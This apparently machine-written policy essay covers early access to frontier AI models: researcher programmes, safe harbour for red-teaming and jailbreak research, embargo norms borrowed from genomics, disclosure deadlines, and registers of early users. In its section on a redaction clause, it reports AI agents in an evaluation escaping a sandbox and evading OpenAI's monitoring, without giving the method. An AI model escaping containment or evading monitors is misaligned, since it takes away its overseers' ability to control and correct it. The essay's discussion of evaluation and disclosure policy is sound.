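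OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) fit on a single page. They allowed researchers to use the models "only for safety research purposes", which ruled out a start-up that wanted to get its product ready early. The terms didn't define safety research. Someone who used o3-mini to write code for an alignment experiment could plausibly claim to comply, although the invitation was clearly about studying the model. A labour economist who wanted to measure the model's effect on jobs would have found it harder to make that claim.

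Researchers couldn't share their access, so OpenAI knew who was using the model and could more easily spot stolen or borrowed accounts. But a colleague without separate approval couldn't repeat an experiment before launch, when catching a mistake would have been most useful.

OpenAI could review prompts and answers to enforce the terms. It could hardly have detected misuse without some review, but researchers with secret test questions had to expose them to the company whose model they were testing. The EU's Code of Practice later gave evaluators more protection against this exposure.

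OpenAI could change or cancel the service, and could withdraw any feature without notice. It needed some power of this kind in case a model turned out to be dangerous. But this made long studies risky, because a change to the model partway through could spoil the comparison between early and late results. OpenAI also didn't have to give a reason, so researchers whose findings embarrassed the company couldn't be sure they would be able to finish. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used this power to stop such research.

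The broadest restriction barred researchers from distilling the models (training another model to imitate them) or using their outputs to train any model. This protected OpenAI from competitors who might copy an expensive model cheaply. It also ruled out ordinary safety work, such as training a small classifier on o3-mini's answers to recognise deception. A narrower ban on training general-purpose or competing models would have protected most of OpenAI's commercial interest and allowed the classifier.

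OpenAI also banned attempts to extract its technology. This obviously protected trade secrets, but it kept researchers from testing how well the model resisted extraction. The terms also included a standard ban on breaking the law or infringing other people's intellectual property and privacy.

Finally, feedback was optional, and OpenAI could use any feedback it got without restriction. Researchers therefore didn't have to work as unpaid testers, and OpenAI avoided later arguments about who owned an idea. But the additional terms didn't require researchers to tell OpenAI if they found a dangerous ability, which would now be a serious omission for a model that can attack real systems.

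### What the companies offer in 2026

OpenAI doesn't seem to have repeated that open call for unreleased models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* describes a standing offer of up to $1,000 in credits for models that are already public. The offer is open to anyone at a university or research organisation, and to non-profits that do research, in countries that OpenAI serves.

The grants are small for serious work with AI agents. Running METR and Redwood's agents in the Hugging Face investigation cost about $400,000, as much as 400 of these grants. The process is also slow, because OpenAI reviews applications every three months and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credits. Someone who applied when GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July 2026 would have waited for the September review and probably received credits between late October and mid-November, after Astra had replaced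 Sol.

In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship with a stipend, mentoring and computing support from September to February. Fellows get credits but no access to internal systems. OpenAI has also promised 100,000 academic researchers free use of ChatGPT's most advanced models, which should help researchers who use the models as tools more than those who study them. Researchers who want less restricted models have to go through specialist routes, such as OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which admits only selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

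Anthropic gave selected safety researchers access to Claude from 2022, before it was on sale, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Its later External Researcher Access Program is open to more people and offers free credits for safety and alignment research, but it excludes non-public models, so participants don't get the pre-release access that the first researchers had.

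Anthropic is more generous to scientists who use Claude as a tool. It offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to academic and non-profit laboratories, and up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science programme. Biologists and chemists still have to use the weaker Opus models, because Fable blocks professional biology queries. Anthropic is setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to the stronger Mythos models, and has enrolled the first participants.

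Google has offered academics credits for its public Gemini models. None of the three companies seems to have a standing programme for independent safety researchers to apply for models before release. Anthropic's promise of permanent access is for outside evaluators (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

### Safe harbour

Safety researchers often have to behave like attackers. Someone testing whether a model will help make a weapon has to ask it for that help, and the company's monitors may not be able to tell the test from a real attempt. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue people who do such research in good faith and follow stated rules. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for this research.

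In 2024 the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that the leading companies make both promises, and several hundred people signed an open letter in support. Longpre's group argued that companies' own access programmes were no substitute, because a company that picks its researchers can leave out its critics. The group suggested letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, and giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

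Companies have adopted safe harbours unevenly, and have been more willing to protect people who report ordinary security flaws than people who test a model's behaviour. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that other companies can adopt. Anthropic pays for reports of some weaknesses through HackerOne. It also has an address for reporting jailbreaks, but that doesn't itself give researchers permission to look for them.

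OpenAI offers researchers less protection. Those in its credit programme must still follow the usage policies, and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells anyone banned because of their research to appeal through the help centre, so OpenAI decides appeals against its own bans. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, citing TechCrunch, reports that five researchers lost access to OpenAI's cyber programme because of what the company called a technical error.

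Criminals would claim to be researchers, so there is good reason to require registration before risky tests and a prompt report afterwards. But a registered university team should still be able to tell whether it will lose its account over its next experiment.

### Open application or invitation?

A geneticist who wants data can apply to a data access committee through a published process, and can revise the request and reapply if it is refused. Researchers with no connection to the committee can get access if their study is suitable.

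AI researchers have something similar only for public models. OpenAI publishes its eligibility rules and the months in which it reviews applications, and lets people apply for further grants. It ties credits to the applicant's institution, as NIH does with data access, so researchers who change universities must apply again. Anthropic reserves "sole discretion" over who gets AI for Science credits. For unreleased models, researchers mostly depend on knowing somebody at the company.

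Inviting researchers directly lets a company move quickly, choose people whose work it knows, and keep the group small enough to monitor. Speed matters when a model will be public in two weeks, because a committee that took two months to choose researchers would finish after the release. Security is another reason to limit numbers, as the leak of Meta's LLaMA model showed.

The disadvantage is that researchers who need another invitation have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, as launch partners do. Secrecy makes this worse. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter defended METR's silence about any special access, saying other groups would otherwise badger the companies for the same access. Another replied that companies can easily say no. The reply is more convincing, at least for models already on sale, because researchers can't argue for fair access if they don't know what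 others have.

Applicants can't easily prepare for an invitation. Nardo had expected security to be the main obstacle, but Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners because of their critical software, and the June export directive then made nationality decisive. A small non-profit could have spent heavily on security and still had no chance. Kembery and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies publish their criteria for widening, withdrawing and refusing access, so that such a group would at least know what to spend its money on.

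By vetting researchers before a model is ready, companies could get most of the speed of inviting them directly. Researchers would apply through an open call once a year, with their institution's signature and a description of their work. Those who passed would join a pool, and the company could give some of them each new model on the day it goes to outside testers. It could reserve a share of places for people who had never had early access, so that the pool wasn't limited to people the company already knew. An outside body could choose some of the members, which would make it easier to include critics.

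A pool of a few dozen teams might be enough for studying models, because everyone benefits when one good team finds a flaw. A larger pool would help when models are used to speed up research, because every team left out works more slowly. A company short of computing power will find this wider access harder to provide before launch, but it could start with its public models by lifting the AI-research safeguards for people in the pool and offering them more than $1,000.

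## Limits on what early users may publish

People who get a model or dataset early often have to keep quiet about it for a while. The producer may want to publish first, a company may want to control its launch, or a flaw may need fixing before attackers learn of it. Contracts tend to cover all these cases with the word "confidential", even though a restriction that suits one purpose can be far too long or too broad for another.

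| What the delay protects | What it should cover | When it should end |
|---|---|---|
| The producer's credit | Analyses the producer has said it will publish | When the producer publishes, or on a fixed date |
| A launch | The unreleased model and its scores | On launch day, or on a fixed date if there is no launch |
| Users of flawed software | Details that would help an attacker | When users have had time to install a fix, or at a deadline |

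### Protecting the producer's credit

ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, is a large consortium that maps which parts of the human genome are biochemically active. It released data before its own papers were ready, under what geneticists call a publication moratorium. Its rules (ENCODE, 2012) let anyone download and analyse the data, and publish on individual genes straight away. Only analyses of the whole dataset had to wait nine months to be published. The wait applied to talks, meeting abstracts and blog posts as well as papers.

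According to *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)*, the nine-month wait began on the day the producers submitted the data, and ENCODE displayed the date for each dataset. The wait ended early if the producers published before then. For example, if a laboratory submitted data on 1 March, everyone else could publish from 1 December, or from August if the laboratory published that month.

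Most projects had no such rule. Joly, Dove and colleagues (2012), in *Open science and community norms*, surveyed the policies of 53 genomics projects and found moratoria in 25% of them. Another restriction, under which the project reviews a user's draft before publication, was about as common, at 28%. The moratoria differed a good deal:

| Project | What had to wait | Latest end |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic Association Information Network (2006) | All publications and presentations | 9 months |
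| ENCODE (2008) | Global analyses | 9 months |
| 1000 Genomes Project (2010) | The first global analyses | No fixed date |
| International Cancer Genome Consortium (2010) | Global analyses | 12 months after a set amount of data was out, and never more than 2 years after release |

The cancer consortium's rule is complicated because the consortium released data continuously. Without a final limit, users might reasonably wonder whether each new batch restarted the waiting period for publication.

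#### The complaint about ENCODE

On 5 September 2012 ENCODE published 30 coordinated papers, and some geneticists were annoyed. thirdwave's *Nature's Embargo System*, a repost of a scientist's complaint, quotes the geneticist Daniel MacArthur, who thought insiders had known of ENCODE's progress through conferences and hallway conversations. Many others who could have used the data had not heard about it, and MacArthur put them "6-12 months behind in their analyses". The scientist blames the journals, which set the publication schedule and built in an embargo from the start.

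MacArthur's figure is an estimate, and the nine-month moratorium probably wasn't the main cause of the delay. According to ENCODE's rules page, most of the released datasets were already outside the moratorium in February. Writing on the day of publication, the project's lead analysis coordinator counted more than 100 publications that already used the data (Birney, 2012, *encode my own thoughts*). The people who fell behind were mostly free to use the data but didn't know it. A prominent notice when each dataset came out would have helped them more than a shorter moratorium.

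#### Should public data carry any limits?

In *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data* (2019), Amann, Baichoo and colleagues argued against restrictions on the use of public genomic data. In their view, the Fort Lauderdale Agreement contradicts itself by asking for both unrestricted release and respect for the data producers' wish to publish first. Some scientists had stretched the second request so far that they expected outsiders to ask permission before using public data, in some cases even after the producers had published.

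Amann and colleagues also make a practical argument. Public databases hold hundreds of thousands of datasets, with no comprehensive automatic way to track which ones their producers have published on, so someone who analyses five thousand at once can't realistically check each one. Amann and colleagues would rather reward producers directly, with citable identifiers for datasets and university careers for people who mainly generate data. They make an exception for sensitive human data. ENCODE itself had dropped its moratorium by then.

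This case is strong where the producer is a large, well-funded centre, but weaker for some biobanks and long-running health studies. *Balancing protection of participants and other stakeholders with openness* (Nyachowe, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defends an embargo at MADIVA, an African research hub. MADIVA uses records going back as far as 2003 from about 20,000 households in rural South Africa and 33,000 in Nairobi. A rich foreign laboratory could analyse these faster than the people who assembled them. If that kept happening, local institutions would find it harder to win grants and might stop collecting the data. Nyachowe and colleagues add that local researchers make fewer mistakes because they understand the setting, which is plausible, though they don't test it.

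MalariaGEN, a malaria genetics network working largely in Africa, had the same worry and withheld each dataset for nine months. Joly and colleagues accept this as an exception but generally prefer a moratorium to withholding data.

Biobanks can also get credit without an embargo by becoming co-authors. *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies* looked at 147,656 articles that mention a biobank and found that, on average, 59.6% of the articles mentioning a given biobank had a co-author from its team. For the biobanks with the most impact, the figure was 44%. Co-authorship often lets outsiders skip a long application, but it gives the biobank's staff some influence over the paper's conclusions.

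*A roadmap for equitable reuse of public microbiome data* (Hug, Hatzenpichler and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gentler measure, a machine-readable tag showing that a dataset's creators would like to hear from anyone planning to reuse it. The tag would solve the tracking problem, but people may ignore it. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reports a survey in which fewer than 20% of those who used NIH's database contacted the people who had collected the data, although the database's coordinators encouraged them to.

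A moratorium therefore seems fair when data producers did years of work that isn't visible in the data and their rivals are much better equipped. It should name the analyses it covers and end on a published date. AI developers rarely need this protection, since their reward comes from selling the model. Outside researchers who build a new test may need it, because a developer that has their results could announce the main finding in its system card before they write their paper.

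### Protecting a launch

A company has a reasonable claim to announce its own product. Publishing early results can tip off competitors or move a share price, and the results may describe a version the company later changes. None of these reasons for an embargo lasts much beyond launch day. The embargo still needs an end date if the company never launches the model, because staff may keep using the model internally, where it can also cause harm.

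The terms that testers have disclosed often go further than this. When OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network in 2023 to recruit outside experts, it warned them that projects were often subject to non-disclosure agreements or would stay confidential indefinitely. In August 2025 METR disclosed that its report on GPT-5, unlike the other reports on its website, had required review and approval by OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it. That justifies checking the report for secrets, but it is less clear why the communications staff needed to approve it.

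More recent terms are mixed. No company could veto METR's industry-wide report in early 2026, but Charnock and colleagues point out that METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission. In METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. This came close to a veto, because almost everything the evaluators learned on site was non-public.

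Dario Amodei has proposed narrower limits for evaluators at Anthropic. The company could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive material weakens this protection, because a damaging finding, such as that a model sabotages its users' code, is also highly commercially sensitive.

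Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of an assessment's findings as long as the public learned its purpose and dates. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. Suppose a company hosts ten assessments and blocks the three worst. Readers would see seven reassuring reports and only the purpose and dates of the other three. They would probably guess that the missing findings were bad, which gives the company some reason not to use the clause, but they wouldn't learn what had gone wrong or whether anyone had fixed it.

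#### FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems private so that developers couldn't train models on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%.

At about the same time, Epoch revealed in an updated version of its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Few people noticed until January, when a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's support. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch was still preparing a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training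 on the material.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and it scored about 10%. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better set-up in December, and had tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The released model was also a different version from the one OpenAI had announced. For these reasons, Epoch's result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated in December.

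OpenAI could fairly ask Epoch not to mention an unreleased model or its score, but Epoch could have named OpenAI as the benchmark's funder in November without revealing anything about o3. The mathematicians could then have considered this when deciding whether to contribute, and readers would have known in December that the company announcing the score had paid for the benchmark and seen most of the answers.

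#### The Leaderboard Illusion

Early testers can also mislead the public by publishing only their best result. On the website LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Developers can also test unreleased models there under code names.

In April 2025 Singh, Nan and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Cohere, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the months before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. The data are valuable because developers can train on them. In one of the paper's experiments, adding them to a model's training data raised its win rate on a related test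 from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The paper's simulations suggested that a developer could gain around 100 points by testing ten variants and keeping the best. LMArena replied that this confuses picking a good model with cheating, since the best of ten different models really is better than the average one. It added that any developer could test privately, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it lists a score only for the model a developer releases. It also argued that new votes after the release would correct a score that was initially too high by chance.

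A rough calculation supports LMArena's position about luck. If a variant gets 3,000 votes against an equal opponent, chance typically moves its rating by about 6 points. The luckiest of 27 identical variants would score about 13 points too high, which could change a close ranking but is far less than 100 points. Most of the gain in the simulations comes from real differences between the variants.

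A model variant can be better at winning votes without being better at anything else. Meta's launch announcement cited the score of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, that ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its own rules.

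Singh and colleagues want a limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores. Cohere competes with the companies it criticised, but that doesn't affect the count of 27. As a simpler first step, the site could publish on launch day how many variants the developer had tested and the range of their scores. The launch would no longer need protection by then, and the developer could still keep the designs of unused variants secret.

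### Giving people time to fix a flaw

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in software tells the maker privately and withholds the details while the maker prepares a fix, because publishing immediately would help attackers before users could protect themselves. Most security researchers set a deadline for publication, since a careless maker could otherwise ignore the report.

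Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, sets the best-known deadline, giving the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If a fix comes out in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, because attackers can use them against anyone who hasn't yet updated. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

Anthropic adopted similar terms for flaws that its models find in other people's software. Its default deadline is also 90 days, or seven if the flaw is under attack, and it normally waits about 45 days after a fix before publishing the details. A flaw fixed on day 90 could therefore stay partly secret until about day 135. For some of Mythos Preview's early findings, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from the full report. The hash doesn't reveal the finding, but anyone can later check that it matches the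 report, which proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash.

OpenAI's disclosure policy, published in June 2025, sets no deadline by default. This helps a volunteer who needs five months to fix a complicated bug, but a large company could also take five months to fix a simple one while its customers don't know they are exposed.

Governments have set some deadlines too. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This warning is private, so the deadline doesn't determine when the public should get the details.

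AI makes a 90-day wait before publishing a flaw look too long, because a model like GPT-6 Astra can build a working attack within days, but also too short, because the people who have to write the fixes can't keep up. Anthropic's ledger of flaws listed 26,153 findings on 8 September. If Anthropic had reported them all by then, a strict 90-day rule would make them all public by 7 December, but the ledger had recorded only 217 fixes by early November.

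One option is to set the deadline according to who has to fix the flaw. A company with a paid security team could get 45 days for a serious flaw, while a volunteer project could get 90, with extensions if it is making progress and an offer of help from the finder. The finder should also report the most dangerous flaws first, since a volunteer who receives 300 reports at once can't meet all the deadlines.

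Flaws in the AI model itself usually need to stay secret for less time, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for everyone at once. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the Fable 5 jailbreak within 18 days of the government's directive, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak shouldn't normally have to stay silent for three months. Open-weight models are the exception, since the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded. Some dangerous details, such as a prompt that gets an open-weight model to give useful help with a pathogen, may have to stay secret indefinitely.

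### A clause that allows redaction but no veto

A contract between a developer and an evaluator could keep these purposes apart with terms like the following:

1. The evaluator decides what its report concludes. The developer may point out factual errors, but may not change, remove or delay a conclusion.
2. The evaluator may publish from the day the model launches, or 60 days after finishing its work if there has been no launch.
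3. The developer has ten business days before publication to read the draft. It may redact a detail only if the detail would help someone attack a system, steal a model or get round its safeguards.
4. The evaluator marks each redaction in the published text and states whether it affects the evidence for a conclusion.
5. A redaction ends 30 days after a fix is available, or after 120 days in any case. A neutral expert named in the contract settles disputes within five business days, and may extend a redaction if the detail is still dangerous.
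6. The evaluator may disclose at any time who paid for the work and what access it had, without naming an unannounced model.
7. Nothing in the contract stops the evaluator from reporting a serious danger to the authorities or warning someone whose systems are at risk.

METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI is a good test because the actual terms were so broad. There was no launch to protect, so the 60-day limit would have applied. OpenAI could have redacted any passwords in the transcripts, as well as the exact flaw that let its agents out of the sandbox, until it fixed that flaw. It couldn't have removed the evaluators' judgement of why the agents behaved as they did, or their complaint that the first set of transcripts had gaps.

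The published report described its methods, the evaluators' limited access and the significance of the redactions, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have used its full power. The clause would mainly have protected the evaluators if OpenAI, or another company in its place, had been less cooperative.

A passage showing how an agent had avoided OpenAI's monitoring would be the hardest to handle, because it would be evidence for a conclusion but could also teach later agents the method. Under the clause, the report would state that the agent had avoided the monitors, leave out the method, and note that the omitted material mattered. Readers would have to trust the evaluators for up to four months, or longer if the expert agreed to an extension. This is a real drawback, but a smaller one than never learning that the monitors had failed.

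OpenAI would probably object that the clause doesn't protect trade secrets, such as how it trains its agents. The parties could address this by listing specific secrets before the work starts. An embarrassing result is much harder to withhold under a list that names a training method than under the words "commercially sensitive". Hugging Face would have had no say in that list or the rest of the contract, so the last term lets the evaluators warn it directly.

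## Keeping a record of early access

Even an evaluator that is allowed to disclose its funding and access can describe only its own part in a release. Outsiders have had to piece together the rest of the early access given in 2026 from launch announcements, system cards and leaks to reporters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that developers have adopted system cards unevenly. The review leaves out recording and reporting to keep its scope manageable.

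### What the record should contain

To judge an early-access decision, a reader would need to know:

- who had the model, and in what role or roles
- who approved them, and whether a government had a say
- which version they had, and whether the public later got the same one
- when their access began and ended, and when everyone else's began
- what they wanted the model for
- which safeguards the developer had removed or loosened for them
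- what money passed between the two, in either direction
- what came of it, such as flaws fixed or safeguards changed

One omission can undermine the rest of the record, as happened when OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score and few readers knew that the company had supported the benchmark.

### How genomics does it

Geneticists write down their plans before a project starts, and NIH publishes a list of the people who use its controlled data.

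The plans go back to the project descriptions that the Fort Lauderdale Agreement of 2003 asked data producers to publish. According to the abridged text in *Genomic data sharing*, these were to be "a new type of scientific publication". Funders were supposed to keep a central overview of all the projects.

The marker papers recommended at the 2009 Toronto meeting serve much the same purpose. The pig consortium presented its plans at a conference that November and set them out in *Pig genome sequence*, so anyone could later compare them with what it did. An AI developer could similarly announce, before the first partner gets a model, roughly how many partners it will admit, for what purpose and for how long. People would then notice if partners had access for six weeks when the developer had announced two.

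NIH's list began with users' names, institutions and approved research, under the core terms of NIH (2008). NIH's *HeLa Genome Data Use Agreement*, which covers the genome of a widely used cancer cell line, adds the project's name, a statement of the planned research and a summary for non-specialists. It also requires scientists to report annually on how they used the data. The NIH wording collected in Law Insider's *Public Posting of Approved Users’ Research Use Statement* also lets NIH list the cloud provider and any resulting publications.

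Keeping such a list is routine, even on a large scale. NIH (2018) counted 42,292 approved requests by July of that year, so a similar list could easily cover the few hundred organisations in Project Glasswing. Each approval covers the lead scientist's staff and trainees, but only the lead scientist's name has to appear in public.

The NIH list has no fields for financial ties or refused applications, so it isn't a complete model for recording early access to AI. Those details matter more when a company chooses among its own customers, investors and critics than when a public agency grants access.

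### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar disclosure laws for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

#### California

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer could probably comply by writing that two outside organisations had tested the model for cyber and biological risks. It wouldn't have to name them or give the dates, the version they tested or the fee.

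The law's definition of "deploy" determines when the report is due. Giving a model to any third party for use counts as deployment, unless it is done "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A bank that uses a new model to find flaws in its own systems isn't evaluating the model, so the developer should publish the report by the time the bank gets access. This rule usefully stops a developer from putting off the report by calling its first release a preview. Launch partners are harder to classify. Jane Street ran Astra on its internal coding benchmarks, which looks like evaluation, but a trading firm also has commercial reasons to see a model early.

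The report must give the model's release date, its intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions, so it needn't include special terms for one partner. A "substantially modified" version requires a new report, but developers write their own criteria for what counts as substantial, so it is unclear whether a version with reduced safeguards would need one.

Developers may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can, and keep the original for five years.

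#### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duty on evaluators has the same wording as California's.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further on ownership by requiring a privately held developer to file a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%, although US securities law usually makes much smaller stakes public. These filings would show a cloud company's large investment, but not any early access that came with it.

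New York could require more without a new law. The state office in charge of the act may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. A register of early users seems to qualify, at least for models with reduced safeguards. A rule about launch partners' commercial terms might be harder to justify on safety grounds.

#### Illinois

With SB 315, signed in July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the duty on evaluators but requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare many releases. It also requires the same ownership filing as New York. Its definition of "deploy" excludes access for "researching"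 a model as well as for developing or evaluating it, so more kinds of early access can happen before a report is due.

The annual audits start on 1 January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kinds of information they reviewed. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

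So Illinois will require much better records of its auditors than of the evaluators who test the models. Under this law, an evaluator could own shares in the developer and neither would have to disclose it. The auditor can check whether the developer properly summarised its evaluators' involvement, but the law doesn't require a list of early users for the auditor to check. A New York State Senate bill introduced in 2026 would add outside verification to the RAISE Act.

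#### The EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice requires the most detail, though only from companies that choose to sign it. They must give a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time they place a model on the EU market. If the office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

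According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the model report must include:

- the versions of the model on the market or in use, with "differences in systemic risk mitigations and systemic risks"
- "a description of the access and other resources provided to" internal and external evaluators
- "an explanation of the choice of evaluator based on the qualification criteria"
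- any available reports by those evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow
- how the company decided to go ahead, including "whether input from external actors informed such a decision"

Evaluators can tell the AI Office themselves what access they had, instead of leaving it to the developer. An evaluator that wanted twenty days and got three could then explain what it had been unable to test.

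The last item could matter for the dispute over the White House's role. A company that limited a launch at the US government's request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, should have to report this to the AI Office when it brings the model to Europe, leaving out only what national security law requires it to withhold. European officials might therefore learn more about an American release decision than the American public does.

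The public won't learn much of this, because the AI Office treats the reports as confidential. Companies publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary doesn't have to mention who had access.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Since 2025, for signatories |
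| Evaluators | Extent of involvement | Extent of involvement | Extent of involvement, machine-readable | Access, resources, reason for choice and available reports |
| Names of other early users | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Financial ties | Not required | Large owners | Large owners; auditors' conflicts | Evaluators must be financially independent |
| Main reader | Public | Public; the state for ownership | Public; the state for ownership | AI Office |
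| How long developers keep records | 5 years for unredacted reports | 5 years for unredacted reports | 5 years; audit reports until 5 years after the model's withdrawal | 10 years after release |

#### Who is left out

None of these rules requires a developer to name its security partners, launch partners, investors with early access, or independent researchers who use a model for their own work. The rules cover the developer's staff only indirectly, through confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. They also don't require developers to name partners chosen with the US government's help. The White House framework reportedly requires detailed logs, but the framework is unpublished.

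Early users have almost no obligations. Under New York's law, companies that only use, license, host or build on other companies' models aren't frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A bank that has a model with reduced safeguards therefore has no duty under the law to disclose that fact.

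### A sample register

Suppose a developer called Larkspur plans to release a model, Heron 2, on 24 May 2027. It gives early access to an evaluator, Quayside, and two partners: Brindle, which makes software for hospitals, and Tarn, a cloud company that owns part of Larkspur.

In the register below, "at once" means the day access starts. "At launch" means 24 May or, if Larkspur cancels the launch, 60 days after the recipient's access ends. A regulator could read everything from the start.

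| Field | Quayside | Tarn | Brindle | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and type | 013, safety evaluator | 014, cloud company | 015, health software maker | Public at once |
| Purpose | Test for hacking and sabotage | Prepare to host the model | Fix flaws in its own products | Public at once |
| Safeguards | Tested with and without | Same as public version | Fewer refusals on cybersecurity | Public at once |
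| Names of recipient and model | Quayside, Heron 2 | Tarn, Heron 2 | Brindle, Heron 2 | Public at launch |
| Access before launch | 5–30 April | 3–23 May | 10–23 May | Public at launch |
| Same version as at launch? | No, an earlier one | Yes | Yes | Public at launch |
| Approved by | Larkspur | Larkspur | Larkspur, at a government agency's suggestion | Public at launch |
| Financial ties | Fixed fee of $180,000 from Larkspur | Owns 8% of Larkspur | Pays Larkspur the standard price | Public at launch |
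| Result | Report published, with one redaction | Service ready | 41 flaws found, 33 fixed | Public at launch |
| Exact build and filters switched off | Build 52, all filters | Build 61, none | Build 61, exploit filter | Regulator only |
| Staff with access | 6 named people | 30 named people | 12 named people | Regulator only |
| Unfixed flaws | None | None | Details of 8 | Regulator only, until fixed |

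Even this small register raises good questions. Tarn had the model for 21 days and Brindle for 14, although Brindle, not Tarn, had hospitals to protect. Tarn may have needed the extra week to set up its servers, or Larkspur may have granted it because Tarn owns 8% of the company. Quayside had 20 business days but tested an earlier version, so a reader would want to know what Larkspur changed afterwards.

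Larkspur could fill in most of this from its contracts and account records. The number of companies would also be manageable. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reports that the people who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety rules expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 developers. The results would take the most work to fill in, and partners might be tempted to exaggerate them, so a regulator should check a few entries each year.

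### Would a public list help thieves?

A register of partners could show thieves whom to target. Someone who wants a model with fewer safeguards would probably find it easier to steal a login from Brindle than to break into Larkspur. Partners' names can also reveal product plans. If three carmakers appear in the register, Larkspur's competitors may guess what it will announce next.

The register avoids much of this by publishing the names later. While Brindle has early access, the public sees only that a health software maker has an unnamed model. This still reveals a little, especially in an industry with two or three companies, where the developer could use a broader category. Competitors wouldn't learn much from the fact that Larkspur has an unreleased model, since leading developers nearly always do.

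Aspen Digital makes a good case for publishing the rules, but its proposal doesn't settle whether to publish the names of those who get early access. NIH names the users of sensitive data, but its experience isn't decisive either, because a thief who got into a geneticist's account couldn't use the data to attack a power station, as they might with a frontier model.

AI companies often name their early partners, but most of those partners have large security teams or sell security. A rural water company that gets the same model has more reason to stay anonymous.

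Delaying publication of partners' names works badly for models like Mythos 5 that are never generally released, because a partner's login stays valuable for as long as the partner has it. For these models, the public register could give the number of partners in each industry and country, and name only those that agree to be named or have already announced their access. It could add the other names once their access ends. Readers could still see, for example, that a programme had forty banks and no water companies, but the regulator would have to check whether a particular bank got in because it was a large customer.

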